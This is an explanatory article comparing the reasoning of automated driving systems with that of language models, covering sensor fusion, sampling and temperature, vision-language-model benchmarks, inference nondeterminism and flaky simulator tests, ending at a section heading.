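# How Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Differs from Reasoning in Language Models, and What That Demands of Language Models in Cars

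## What a driving system and a language model each compute

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car without a human driver. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a unit such as a word or part of a word) after another. Engineers developed the two separately, for different purposes. Since about 2023, researchers have been building language models into driving systems, mostly in the hope that what the models learned from text will help cars handle situations that engineers' rules and recorded driving data do not cover. How well the two work together depends on what each computes.

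Roadworks have closed one lane at an intersection. The traffic light is red, but a police officer next to the cones is waving cars through. Most human drivers would creep forward while watching the officer. A driving system has to reach the same result from camera pixels and laser returns.

Driverless cars do get this kind of scene wrong. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued two recalls at the same time, one over intersections where people direct traffic by hand and one over closed freeway lanes. The first followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported 4,488 affected vehicles, apparently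 the whole fleet, and eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says the trouble is that driving is social behavior as much as rule-following, and asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer.

### The driving pipeline

Engineers have traditionally divided driving into stages that feed one another. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of driving hardware and software, lists perception, localization, prediction, planning and control. Perception and localization, together called state estimation, work out what surrounds the car and where the car is. *Rise of the Autonomous Machines* (Liu and Gaudiot, 2021) gives the timing for one such pipeline, designed for a "Level 4" car, which needs no human driver within set conditions.

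Sensing comes first. In Liu and Gaudiot's pipeline, the cameras deliver 30 images a second. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar each deliver 10 readings a second. The satellite receiver and motion sensors update the car's position 100 times a second. According to *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (2021), these sensors produce about 100 megabytes of raw data every second.

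State estimation turns the stream into a description. Neural networks find objects in the camera images 30 times a second and in the lidar data 10 times a second. A fusion step merges the results into one list, and a tracking step follows each object from one list to the next, both 10 times a second. For each object, the system needs a type, position, heading, speed and size. Localization determines the car's own position and orientation, which take six numbers. The resulting description takes up about 5 megabytes a second. It lists the officer as a pedestrian standing still near some cones, and it includes the waving arm only if somebody built a gesture detector.

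Prediction, which also runs at 10 Hz, takes the tracked list and forecasts where each road user will go. *Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making* (2023) describes software that predicts several possible trajectories for each road user. A trajectory is a planned or expected path with a position for each moment of the next few seconds. A truck inching toward the intersection might stop or go, so the software keeps both possibilities.

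The planner receives these forecasts, the car's own position and speed, and a detailed map with lane markings and local traffic rules. It outputs a trajectory for the car ten times a second, with a speed for each point along it. One pass from new sensor data to an updated trajectory is called a planning cycle. The officer causes the most difficulty at the planning stage, because the red light requires the car to stop and the officer is telling it to go.

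Control adjusts the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the latest trajectory, and uses the car's measured position to correct its course. It receives a plan ten times a second but has to send commands 100 times a second. The commands amount to some 5 kilobytes a second, according to *Programming Autonomous Machines* (2022), so the pipeline reduces every 20,000 bytes of sensor data to one byte of command. If an earlier stage runs late, control must still send a command, and Liu and Gaudiot compare the result to driving blind.

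In the classical pipeline, people wrote most of the decision logic by hand. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, mentions finite-state machines (fixed sets of driving modes with conditions for switching between them) and programs that search a graph of possible paths. Liu and Gaudiot object that engineers must add every unusual case by hand, and that the growing number of rules often makes the planner too slow. Such a planner can handle the waving officer if an engineer anticipated that case.

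The main alternative is an end-to-end system, in which one trained network maps sensor data to a trajectory or to controls. Nobody has to write the officer rule, so there is no written rule to look up. Some of these networks are probabilistic even though they contain no language model. Jiang and colleagues give the examples of VADv2, which samples trajectories, and GenAD and DiffusionDrive, which output a distribution over feasible paths.

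### How a language model answers

A language model has no clock of this kind. It starts from a prompt, which software cuts into tokens. For every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, the network computes a score *z* for how well that token would continue the text. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the "temperature", which the model's operator can set. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A 200-token answer usually takes 200 runs.

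Suppose a model has read a description of the intersection, followed by the words "The car should now". At a temperature of 1, it gives "proceed" a probability of 0.6, "stop" 0.3 and "reverse" 0.1 (the numbers are invented). If asked ten times, it will answer "stop" about three times. Halving the temperature squares each probability, and the formula then rescales the results to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time, although rounding and scheduling on the hardware can still make two runs differ. The procedure doesn't identify the safe answer, so if "stop" had been the most likely token, a temperature near zero would have made the model consistently wrong about the officer.

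Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps take extra time to generate, but they can change the answer because each new token depends on all the text before it. For example, a model that has just written "the officer's signal overrides the light" will usually give "proceed" a higher probability than it would have without that sentence.

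*Chain-of-Thought for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes early driving experiments that used only text. Researchers converted sensor data and traffic rules into sentences, and a language model decided what to do. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video directly. An encoder network turns them into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the vectors for words. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also outputs a driving trajectory or control commands. According to Jiang and colleagues, some VLAs predict points on the path one token at a time, the same way they predict words. Others have a separate decoder for continuous values, such as a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a trajectory.

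A language model can serve a car as adviser, driver or teacher. An adviser describes the scene or suggests a maneuver while conventional software steers. Jiang and colleagues characterize the earliest systems this way. At the intersection, an adviser might report that an officer is overriding the light. A driver outputs the motion itself. EMMA, a large vision-language model (VLM) trained on Waymo's driving data, turns camera images into a trajectory within one network. Engineers use a teacher only in training, not in the car. In VLM-AD, a VLM supplies reasoning labels for a driving model to learn from, and in TeLL-Drive, a large model guides a smaller one that learns by trial and error.

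The language model's role determines how much its random sampling affects the car's movement. If the model drives, a wrong sample becomes a wrong movement unless something else catches it. If it advises a planner, the damage depends on how much weight the planner gives the advice, and designers can limit it further by pairing a slow language model with a fast conventional planner. If it teaches a smaller model, its mistakes can still do harm, but only through what the smaller model learns from them, and engineers can test that model before it drives.

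### The contrast drawn by Yu and colleagues

*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two dimensions of a "fundamental paradigm gap" between the reasoning that driving requires and the reasoning that language models do.

On "goal and determinism", they argue that a driving system exists for safety and control in the physical world, so its reasoning must be "highly deterministic and predictable". Given identical perceptual input, its decisions must remain stable and consistent, because its logic rests on physical laws, traffic regulations and control theory. A language model works in what they call the informational domain. Its reasoning is probabilistic and creative, it prioritizes coherence and plausibility over physical precision, and it can give several valid responses to the same prompt.

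On "input and environment", they contrast the continuous, high-dimensional, noisy data from cameras, lidar and radar, which a car must process in real time, with the discrete symbols of text. They describe a language model as operating in a relatively closed world of linguistic symbols. Even when it uses outside tools to get information, the exchange stays structured.

Yu and colleagues compare a requirement for driving systems with a description of how existing language models behave. Real driving software may not meet that requirement, and the end-to-end networks that sample their trajectories suggest that some of it does not. The requirement also treats two properties as one. Repeatability means that the same input always gives the same output, while stability means that small, irrelevant changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. A car at the intersection will practically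 never receive the same camera image twice, so repeatability alone would not prevent a passing shadow from changing the decision from "stop" to "proceed".

Yu and colleagues still want language models in cars. They propose making reasoning the "cognitive core" of the driving system, which would coordinate the other modules without replacing them. They argue that the bottleneck has been moving from perception to reasoning, though they don't claim that perception and control are fully solved. Part of their evidence is a 2020 analysis of when test cars handed control back to a human, which is old for this field. The Waymo recalls are more recent and also support the argument, because both involved situations where the ordinary rules of the road had stopped applying.

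Researchers expect language models to help most with rare situations, conflicting rules and social cues. Rare situations, which the field calls the long tail, together account for much of the remaining risk. No fleet can record enough examples of all of them, and systems that match patterns tend to fail outside the data they learned from. Commonsense knowledge might make up for some of the missing examples. Social cues include the small changes in speed and distance that merging drivers use to signal whether they will yield, and the posture of pedestrians who are about to cross.

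Yu and colleagues' example of conflicting rules nearly reverses the scene at the intersection. An officer in a temporary construction zone signals a car to stop while the traffic light is green. Yu and colleagues would have the system rank a human officer above a traffic signal, and a traffic signal above map data. In their example the officer's order is also the cautious choice, so a car that mistakenly detects an officer just stops at a green light. But a car that mistakenly detects an officer waving it through a red light drives into cross traffic.

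A ranking of three items is also simple enough for a few lines of conventional code to apply. If a language model adds anything, it probably does so earlier, by recognizing that the person in the vest is an officer and that the wave is meant for this lane. Yu and colleagues call the difficulty in their example "not perceptual but decision-theoretic", but that description fits the Waymo collision poorly. The car was following the officer's directions until something blocked its view, and the ranking doesn't cover what to do when the car can no longer see the officer.

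Yu and colleagues sort the obstacles into seven challenges. Four concern how the car interacts with its immediate surroundings: combining different kinds of sensor signals, guarding against faulty perception and hallucinated objects, balancing response speed against depth of reasoning, and keeping decisions physically feasible. The other three are social: handling long-tail situations, complying with traffic law, and taking part in the unspoken negotiation among road users that the survey calls "the social game".

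The paper's introduction is in some tension with the demand for determinism. It describes a ball rolling into the street. A system that reasons well can infer that an unseen child may follow, and slow down before any child appears. The paper praises this as "probabilistic, context-aware inference" and calls it crucial in an unpredictable world, yet it also uses "probabilistic" to distinguish a language model from a driving system.

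A driving system and a language model can use the same probability differently. Suppose a driving system estimates a 5 percent chance that a child is hidden from view. If it weighs that chance against the harm of hitting a child, slowing down is clearly worth the few lost seconds, and the system will slow the car every time it gets the same input. A language model that gave a 5 percent probability to a sentence about a child would mention the child in about one run out of twenty if it sampled, because sampling picks the output at random according to the model's probabilities.

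Later in the survey, Yu and colleagues suggest a division of labor that might ease the tension. Low-level sensing and control would stay deterministic and physically verifiable, while high-level modules would look up rules, model other people's intentions and arbitrate conflicts. But deciding that an officer's directions override a red light is arbitrating a conflict, and that decision sends the car into the intersection. They require the decision to be the same whenever the input is the same, yet they assign it to the high-level modules, where they would put the language model.

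## From noisy sensor signals to tokens

Yu and colleagues would keep low-level sensing deterministic, but in practice this stage uses probabilities throughout because no sensor measures the world exactly. A VLM starts from some of the same signals but turns them into a very different description of the scene.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records how much light of each color reaches each pixel, so software can use its images to read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. The camera does not measure distance. A small truck nearby and a large truck farther away can look the same, so software has to estimate distance from typical sizes, the road surface or changes between images. Glare, darkness, fog and dirt on the lens make the estimate worse.

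Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. If the reflection arrives after 267 nanoseconds, the light has traveled 80 meters, so the object is 40 meters away. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a company post from August 2026, says lidar has millimeter precision. But lidar can't detect the color of a traffic light, and rain and fog scatter its pulses.

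Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain, fog and dust. It also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, because motion shifts the frequency of the reflection. Yu and colleagues warn that radar signals are hard to interpret. For example, a signal that bounces off a metal barrier can look like a car where there is none.

### Combining uncertain measurements

Suppose a truck is standing near the intersection. Software estimates from the camera image that it is 44 meters away, with a standard deviation of 4 meters, which means that about two-thirds of such estimates fall within 4 meters of the truth. The radar reading is 40 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. If the two errors are independent, the best combination weights each reading by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared):

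distance = (44/4² + 40/0.5²) / (1/4² + 1/0.5²) = 162.75 / 4.0625 ≈ 40.1 m

standard deviation = 1 / √4.0625 ≈ 0.5 m

The radar gets 64 times the camera's weight, so the camera barely changes the distance estimate, but it shows that the object is a truck.

A tracker repeats this calculation as new measurements arrive. Let *x*ₜ be the truck's position and speed at time *t*, and *z*ₜ the measurement at that time. The general rule is the recursive Bayesian update:

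*p*(*x*ₜ | *z*₁…*z*ₜ) ∝ *p*(*z*ₜ | *x*ₜ) ∫ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁) *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *z*₁…*z*ₜ₋₁) d*x*ₜ₋₁

The integral is the prediction, which moves the tracker's previous estimate forward in time. The factor in front of the integral is the correction, which gives more weight to positions that would explain the new measurement.

Say the car is approaching the truck at 10 meters per second. A tenth of a second later, the tracker predicts a distance of 39.1 meters. The truck may have moved in the meantime, so the tracker raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.58 meters. A new radar reading of 39.5 meters then moves the estimate to 39.3 meters and cuts the standard deviation to 0.38 meters.

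If a van now hides the truck, the tracker can only predict the truck's position. In this example, the standard deviation of that prediction grows to about 1 meter after one second without a measurement. A planner that receives this number can leave more room around the truck.

The method depends on accurate error figures. If fog makes the camera estimate much worse and the software still uses an error of 4 meters, the result will look more certain than it is. The two readings may also come from different objects. If the camera estimate had been 60 meters, it would have differed from the radar reading by about five standard deviations, and the software should have checked whether both came from the same object before averaging them.

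The tracker's output still isn't random, because the same measurements always produce the same estimate.

### Turning images into tokens

A VLM receives the truck as part of an image. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how a VLA from the chipmaker NVIDIA turns an image into tokens. An encoder divides an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 640 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and computes a vector of features for each square. It then halves the resolution in both directions, which leaves 160 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.

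These tokens are separate units, but each holds continuous numbers. So Yu and colleagues' contrast between continuous sensor data and discrete symbols describes a text-only model better than a VLM.

Driverless cars often carry six to ten cameras. Seven cameras at this resolution produce 1,120 tokens for a single moment, and four moments produce 4,480, which slows the model down. Alpamayo-R1 can instead use an encoder that merges all the camera images into three grids at right angles to one another, like a floor plan and two side views. The grids take 288 tokens in total, however many cameras the car has. Another encoder, Flex, compresses images from several cameras and moments together, into as little as one-twentieth of the original number of tokens.

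Some detail can be lost when an image is converted to tokens. Through a lens that covers 60 degrees, a police officer 1.8 meters tall and 40 meters away would be about 17 pixels tall in the 448-pixel image. A single token could cover the whole officer, including a waving arm. At 44 meters, the officer would be less than two pixels shorter. A token's vector might still encode such differences, but only if preserving them helped reduce the encoder's training loss.

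*Alpamayo-R1* reports that the three-grid encoder caused little loss in driving performance and that Flex maintained or improved it. Most of the discarded detail evidently doesn't matter for average driving. These results are weaker evidence about details such as an officer's hand, because a rare, small cue has little effect on an average.

The tracker and the VLM end up with different information about the truck:

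| | Tracker | VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 39.3 m | Visual cues such as apparent size and position on the road |
| Speed | Radar measurement, refined over time | Differences between frames, if it receives several |
| Continuity | One track that persists from cycle to cycle | Similar-looking patches in separate images |
| Error | Standard deviation of 0.38 m | No explicit value |

A network can learn to infer much of what the right-hand column lacks. But according to *Alpamayo-R1*, standard VLMs typically process frames independently, without explicit reasoning across time or between cameras. The missing error estimate is harder to replace. When a model writes "40 meters", it assigns a probability to that text, but this doesn't tell us that the true distance probably lies between 39 and 41 meters.

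### Whether the answers depend on the images

A VLM may also answer from general knowledge and make little use of the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions about street scenes. Twelve VLMs received the questions with clean images, images with one of 15 kinds of damage (such as fog, water on the lens or lost frames), or completely black images.

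In one set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o had to identify how another road user was moving. It got 59.0 percent right with clean images and 59.5 percent with black ones, while random guessing would score about 33 percent. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, which gave the model something to guess from. It could also guess that the road user was going straight, since most traffic does. Xie and colleagues had rebalanced the answers to make that guess correct less often, but apparently enough clues remained for the model to beat random guessing.

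Other models did need the images. Without them, Phi-3's score dropped from 54.5 to 17.5 percent, and that of the larger version of Qwen2-VL dropped from 60.0 to 23.5. People scored 93.3 percent with clean images and did much worse with damaged ones. When the question mentioned the damage, several models more often replied that they couldn't tell, so they had some ability to recognize a bad image but rarely used it unprompted. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so DriveBench is more useful as a guide to testing driving models than as a measure of what current ones can do.

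Models did better on the same check in a newer benchmark. *WaymoQA* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 35,000 questions and answers about Waymo recordings, emphasizing situations that often precede crashes. The image questions come with eight camera views. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 39.7 percent without images and 62.4 percent with them, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Training on the WaymoQA questions raised the score with images to 72.9 percent but the score without them only to 40.5, so nearly all the improvement depended on the images.

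Human experts scored 96.1 percent, far higher than the trained model. GPT-5.2, a general model that OpenAI has since replaced, scored 67.4 percent. Some questions come in linked pairs. In one example, the car crosses the center line to avoid a parked motorcycle and then has to deal with an oncoming vehicle. GPT-5.2 answered 67.8 percent of the questions in this part of the test correctly, but it answered both questions correctly in only 60.9 percent of pairs.

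Extra views and frames helped the trained model surprisingly little. On images, it scored 70.8 percent with only the front camera, two points below its score with all eight cameras. On video, raising the rate from 1.2 to 10 frames a second added a tenth of a point. Either few of the questions require side views or precise motion, or the model makes poor use of the extra input, and we can't tell which from the scores.

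A model should sometimes decline to answer, for instance when a passing van hides the officer. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tested this by asking each question twice, once with the camera views needed to answer it and once with some of that evidence missing. A model passed only if it answered correctly the first time and abstained the second.

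When the evidence needed to answer a question was missing, five general-purpose VLMs without extra training still answered 30 to 71 percent of the time. The problem was clearest in questions about motion. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83 percent of these correctly when it had the evidence, but for only 1 percent of them did it also decline to answer when the evidence was missing. It almost always gave an answer, even without the frames that would show motion.

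Training on such pairs helped a great deal, and two of the models then answered without sufficient evidence less than 2 percent of the time. They still got about one question in six wrong when the evidence was complete. The training and test questions also came from the same dataset and were built by the same rules, so the models may have learned to notice only these particular gaps.

### Distances, and objects missed or invented

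VLMs can be much less accurate at estimating distance than the tracker, which had a half-meter error. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five models small enough to plausibly run in a car. One of the tests was STRIDE-QA, which uses front-camera frames without lidar (*STRIDE-QA*, 2025). An answer counted as correct if the distance was within 25 percent of the true value and the heading was within 10 degrees. For a truck 40 meters away, any estimate from 30 to 50 meters would meet the distance requirement. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, got only 18.1 percent right with clean images. Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to Alpamayo-R1, got 9.5 percent. NVIDIA built it mainly to plan trajectories, and it may use spatial information that it can't put into words.

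Mammen and colleagues also compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. On a set of questions about objects and their positions, artificial glare reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1 to 29.5 percent and widened the average gap between its confidence and accuracy from 49.5 to 63.4 points. The gap grew by about as much as accuracy fell, so the model's confidence must have barely changed. A well-designed tracker would have increased its estimate of its own error.

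The largest current models estimate distance much better, at least outside driving. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested models that explore a space to answer questions about it. When given all the relevant views, Anthropic's Opus came within 25 percent of the true distance 84 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so 89 percent of the time. Unlike STRIDE-QA, the test didn't require the right heading, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Of the 23 models, 20 tended to underestimate distance, and even these two typically gave estimates about 5 percent too short, which is 2 meters at a distance of 40 meters. Averaging over more frames reduces random errors but not a consistent bias like this one.

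Consistent answers can also be misleading. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026) points out that a model might give the same distance across several viewpoints because it understands the geometry, or because it has learned a typical answer and ignores changes in the image. *From Sight to Foresight* (2026) found that, in driving and everyday scenes, models did better on directions and spatial relations than on distances and speeds. A VLM might therefore reliably report that the officer is to the left of the cones but judge poorly how soon the car will reach them.

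VLMs also miss objects and invent others. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) argues that missing a pedestrian can be worse than inventing something irrelevant, so it counts any description that omits even one safety-critical object as a failure, however accurate the rest is.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often VLAs fail to mention real objects and how often they invent others in the text they write while driving in a simulator. When a stopped car blocked the lane, all three models mentioned it at least 99 percent of the time. They did worse with a pedestrian in the lane 10 to 20 meters ahead, whom Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned 76 percent of the time and ORION 25 percent. In the pedestrian scenarios, ORION's text contained invented objects 60 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 21 percent for the two Alpamayo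 models.

A model may have detected the pedestrian without mentioning it, since the text covers only part of what the network processes. The Alpamayo models might also well do better on real roads, because NVIDIA trained them there and the simulator's images were unlike their training data. ORION's training data came from the same simulator, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

### Giving the model better spatial information

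Waymo uses a VLM trained with Gemini to give its driving system hints about unusual scenes, including officers' hand signals. But Waymo concluded in an August 2026 post that VLMs "lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own". It gave no test results for this, and it has an interest in the argument over whether cars need lidar, but the conclusion is consistent with the tests of small models above.

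Researchers who want VLMs to do more of the driving can reply that most of these tests withheld information a car would have. For instance, the pairs of questions with and without evidence came from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded with six cameras, five radars and one lidar, according to *OmniSpace* (2026). The models in that test received only the camera images.

One remedy is to train the model on driving scenes. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that such training cut a model's error in estimating distances by 40.9 percent. The paper suggests that the improvement came from learning to judge distance by objects with predictable spacing, such as parked cars, streetlights and dashed lane markings, rather than from precise geometry. That should work on an ordinary street, but roadworks can remove the markings and the parked cars.

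A VLM doesn't have to estimate distance itself if another sensor, such as lidar, can measure it directly. *Offline Vision-Language Navigation with Geometric Goal Localization for Outdoor Environments* (2026) combined a VLM with lidar and measured the distance to four kinds of object. The average error was 0.20 meters, compared with 2.05 meters for a method that relied on visual cues. The 0.20-meter average covers only valid measurements, so it doesn't reflect how often the combination failed to produce one.

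A model also has to learn how to use lidar. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) trained a VLM on camera, lidar and radar data from real bad weather, then tested it on another dataset with camera and lidar input. It beat a model without this training by 0.93 points at night and 1.22 in rain. Adding a lidar view from above did not consistently improve a different driving model that had learned from images alone.

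A model can also receive a record of how the car has been moving, called ego-motion. Alpamayo-R1 receives it along with the images. The car's speed should help a model work out whether the truck is moving or only appears to move because the car is. But a model can also rely on ego-motion instead of the images. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites earlier work in which planners' output hardly changed when researchers severely damaged the images, but changed strongly when the car's reported speed changed. Tests on recorded driving can easily miss this problem, because a car usually continues much as it was already moving.

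## Repeatability, randomness and predictable behaviour

A tracker gives the same estimate whenever it receives the same measurements. Yu and colleagues want a driving system's decisions to be repeatable in the same way, and they see the randomness of language models as an obstacle. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection, arguing that language models are inherently random while cars need safe, repeatable, deterministic actions. But "deterministic" can mean at least four things here, and a system can be deterministic in one sense without being so in the others.

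### Four properties

Two of the four are repeatability and stability. If engineers replayed the camera images from the intersection with the roadworks, a repeatable system would make the same decision again. A stable system would make the same decision even if a cloud had just passed in front of the sun. Stability covers only irrelevant changes, so when the officer raises a hand, the decision should change.

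Calibrated uncertainty means that a system's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If it gives a 70 percent chance that a waiting truck will pull out, trucks should pull out in about 70 of 100 such cases.

A provable bound is a limit that a mathematical proof shows the output will never cross, whatever the input. For example, engineers might prove that the car never drives too fast to stop before the nearest detected obstacle. The proof depends on assumptions, such as how well the brakes work and whether the sensors detected the obstacle.

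### Temperature and sampling

Suppose a language model has to choose between "yield", with a score of 2, and "proceed", with a score of 1. The softmax formula with temperature *T* gives

*p*(yield) = exp(2/*T*) / (exp(2/*T*) + exp(1/*T*))

At a temperature of 1, the probability that the model chooses "yield" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. At 0.5, it rises to 88 percent. Greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score, gives "yield" every time.

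If the model sampled a new decision in every planning cycle, the chance of ten "yields" in a row, about one second of driving, would be 4 percent at a temperature of 1 and 28 percent at 0.5. The car would usually change its decision within a second. A designer could make the car hold each decision for longer, or use greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding is repeatable in theory, but it isn't stable. Suppose the scores are 1.01 for "yield" and 1.00 for "proceed", and a passing shadow lowers the score for "yield" by 0.02. The greedy answer switches from always "yield" to always "proceed". With sampling at a temperature of 1, the same shadow changes the probability of "yield" by only half a percentage point.

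Greedy decoding also hides that the two options were nearly tied, which ten sampled answers would probably have revealed. But the share of samples giving each answer isn't a calibrated measure of uncertainty. A 73 percent probability of "yield" is the chance that the model produces that word, and yielding may be the right decision far more or less often. Mammen and colleagues, for example, measured a wide gap between one model's confidence and its accuracy.

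### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

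A language model adds up thousands of numbers to compute each token's score. Adding them in a different order can alter the score's last digits, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that can decide which one scores higher. A different token can then change the rest of the text.

Other people's use of a server can change a language model's answer to an identical prompt. The server processes requests together in batches, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. Many engineers have instead blamed parallel hardware, on the theory that the additions finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed that this explanation is mostly wrong. When the company ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), every result matched to the last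 bit.

The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". Both are true, so this first split did no harm, but a split between "yield" and "proceed" in a car could.

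Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers, so that they added the numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers now matched. The fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some optimization.

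Others soon built the fix into the programs that run language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that the fix slowed one such program, SGLang, by 34 percent on average. In 50 trials of one prompt, SGLang produced 18 different outputs without the fix and one with it. SGLang can also make sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero by computing the random noise from a number called a seed, so that the same prompt and seed give the same sample.

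Another widely used program, vLLM, has a deterministic mode. According to its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, the mode was still in beta in November 2026 and may reduce speed. It works on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, whereas an earlier version of the page listed NVIDIA's H100 generation or newer as a requirement. The developers have tested it with two vision-language models, of 2 and 4 billion parameters, which are small enough that a car could plausibly run them.

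A car with its own onboard model could avoid most of this problem without the fix, because nobody else is using the model and engineers can keep the batch size constant. But results can still differ between chips and between software versions, so cars in the same fleet with different generations of computer might decide some close cases differently. A car that consulted a model in a data center would also be affected by changes in server load.

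### Randomness in driving software

Driving systems without a language model also use random sampling, sometimes in almost the same way as language models do. An early example is Waymo's *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), which predicts traffic by generating motion tokens as a language model generates words. Each token stands for half a second of movement, with 13 possible values along each of two axes, so there are 169 tokens. For every road user, the network computes a score for each token, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program uses those probabilities to draw a token at random. Sixteen draws make an eight-second forecast. Each draw depends on the earlier tokens of all the road users being modeled, so a forecast can show a car slowing down because a cyclist has started to cross.

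Each such forecast is only one possible future, so Seff and colleagues drew up to 512 from each copy of the network and grouped them into six typical outcomes, each with a probability. In one scene, the most likely outcome was that a turning car would yield to a cyclist, and the second most likely was that it would turn first. *MotionLM* took first place in a public competition for predicting how two road users interact. *SMART* (2024) later used the same idea of predicting motion one token at a time.

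Drawing many samples removes most of the randomness. If the network gives "yield" a probability of 73 percent, the share of yielding cars among 512 draws will typically be within about 2 percentage points of that, because √(0.73 × 0.27 / 512) ≈ 0.02. Drawing many samples also makes it less likely that a rare outcome is missed. An outcome with a probability of 1 percent has a 72 percent chance of not appearing in 32 draws, but only a 0.6 percent chance of not appearing in 512. By contrast, when a language model gives one sampled answer about whether to proceed, the car acts on a single draw.

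Some end-to-end systems, including those with diffusion decoders, sample the car's own trajectory too. Training also adds variation. *VLG-Drive* (2026) trained three versions of a driving network three times each. On a difficult planning test, one version scored 28.4, 30.5 and 30.0 percent with the same training recipe. The paper's main comparison used the first of these runs, and the best version led by 3.4 points. Averaged over all three runs, the lead was 2.0 points. Even if each trained network is perfectly repeatable, retraining gives engineers a different network to test.

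Even software that never samples on purpose can vary from run to run. A driving system consists of many programs that run at once and exchange messages. If an image arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner may have to use the previous one. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator and found that runs with identical settings often differed. It identified Apollo's own lack of determinism as one of the main reasons.

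Simulators also make test results vary between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several causes: the physics engine, rounding, event scheduling, image processing, communication delays and variation in a neural network's running time. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5 percent of its driving tests were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure. The researchers discarded those tests, as is common.

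The rate of flaky tests depends on the setup. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that they were common across two simulators and five test setups. According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same scenario can also pass in one simulator and fail in another. These results don't measure how much real cars vary, since part of the variation comes from the simulator. But they show that Yu and colleagues' requirement that identical input produce identical decisions is stricter than what engineers often get from conventional software, even in a simulation they control.

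Engineers may settle for repeatability within a tolerance, because a two-millimeter difference in where a car stops does not matter for most purposes. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) set a limit on acceptable variation, then repeated scenarios with cars and pedestrians at a T-junction and measured how far their paths differed between runs.

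### How often vision-language models change their answers

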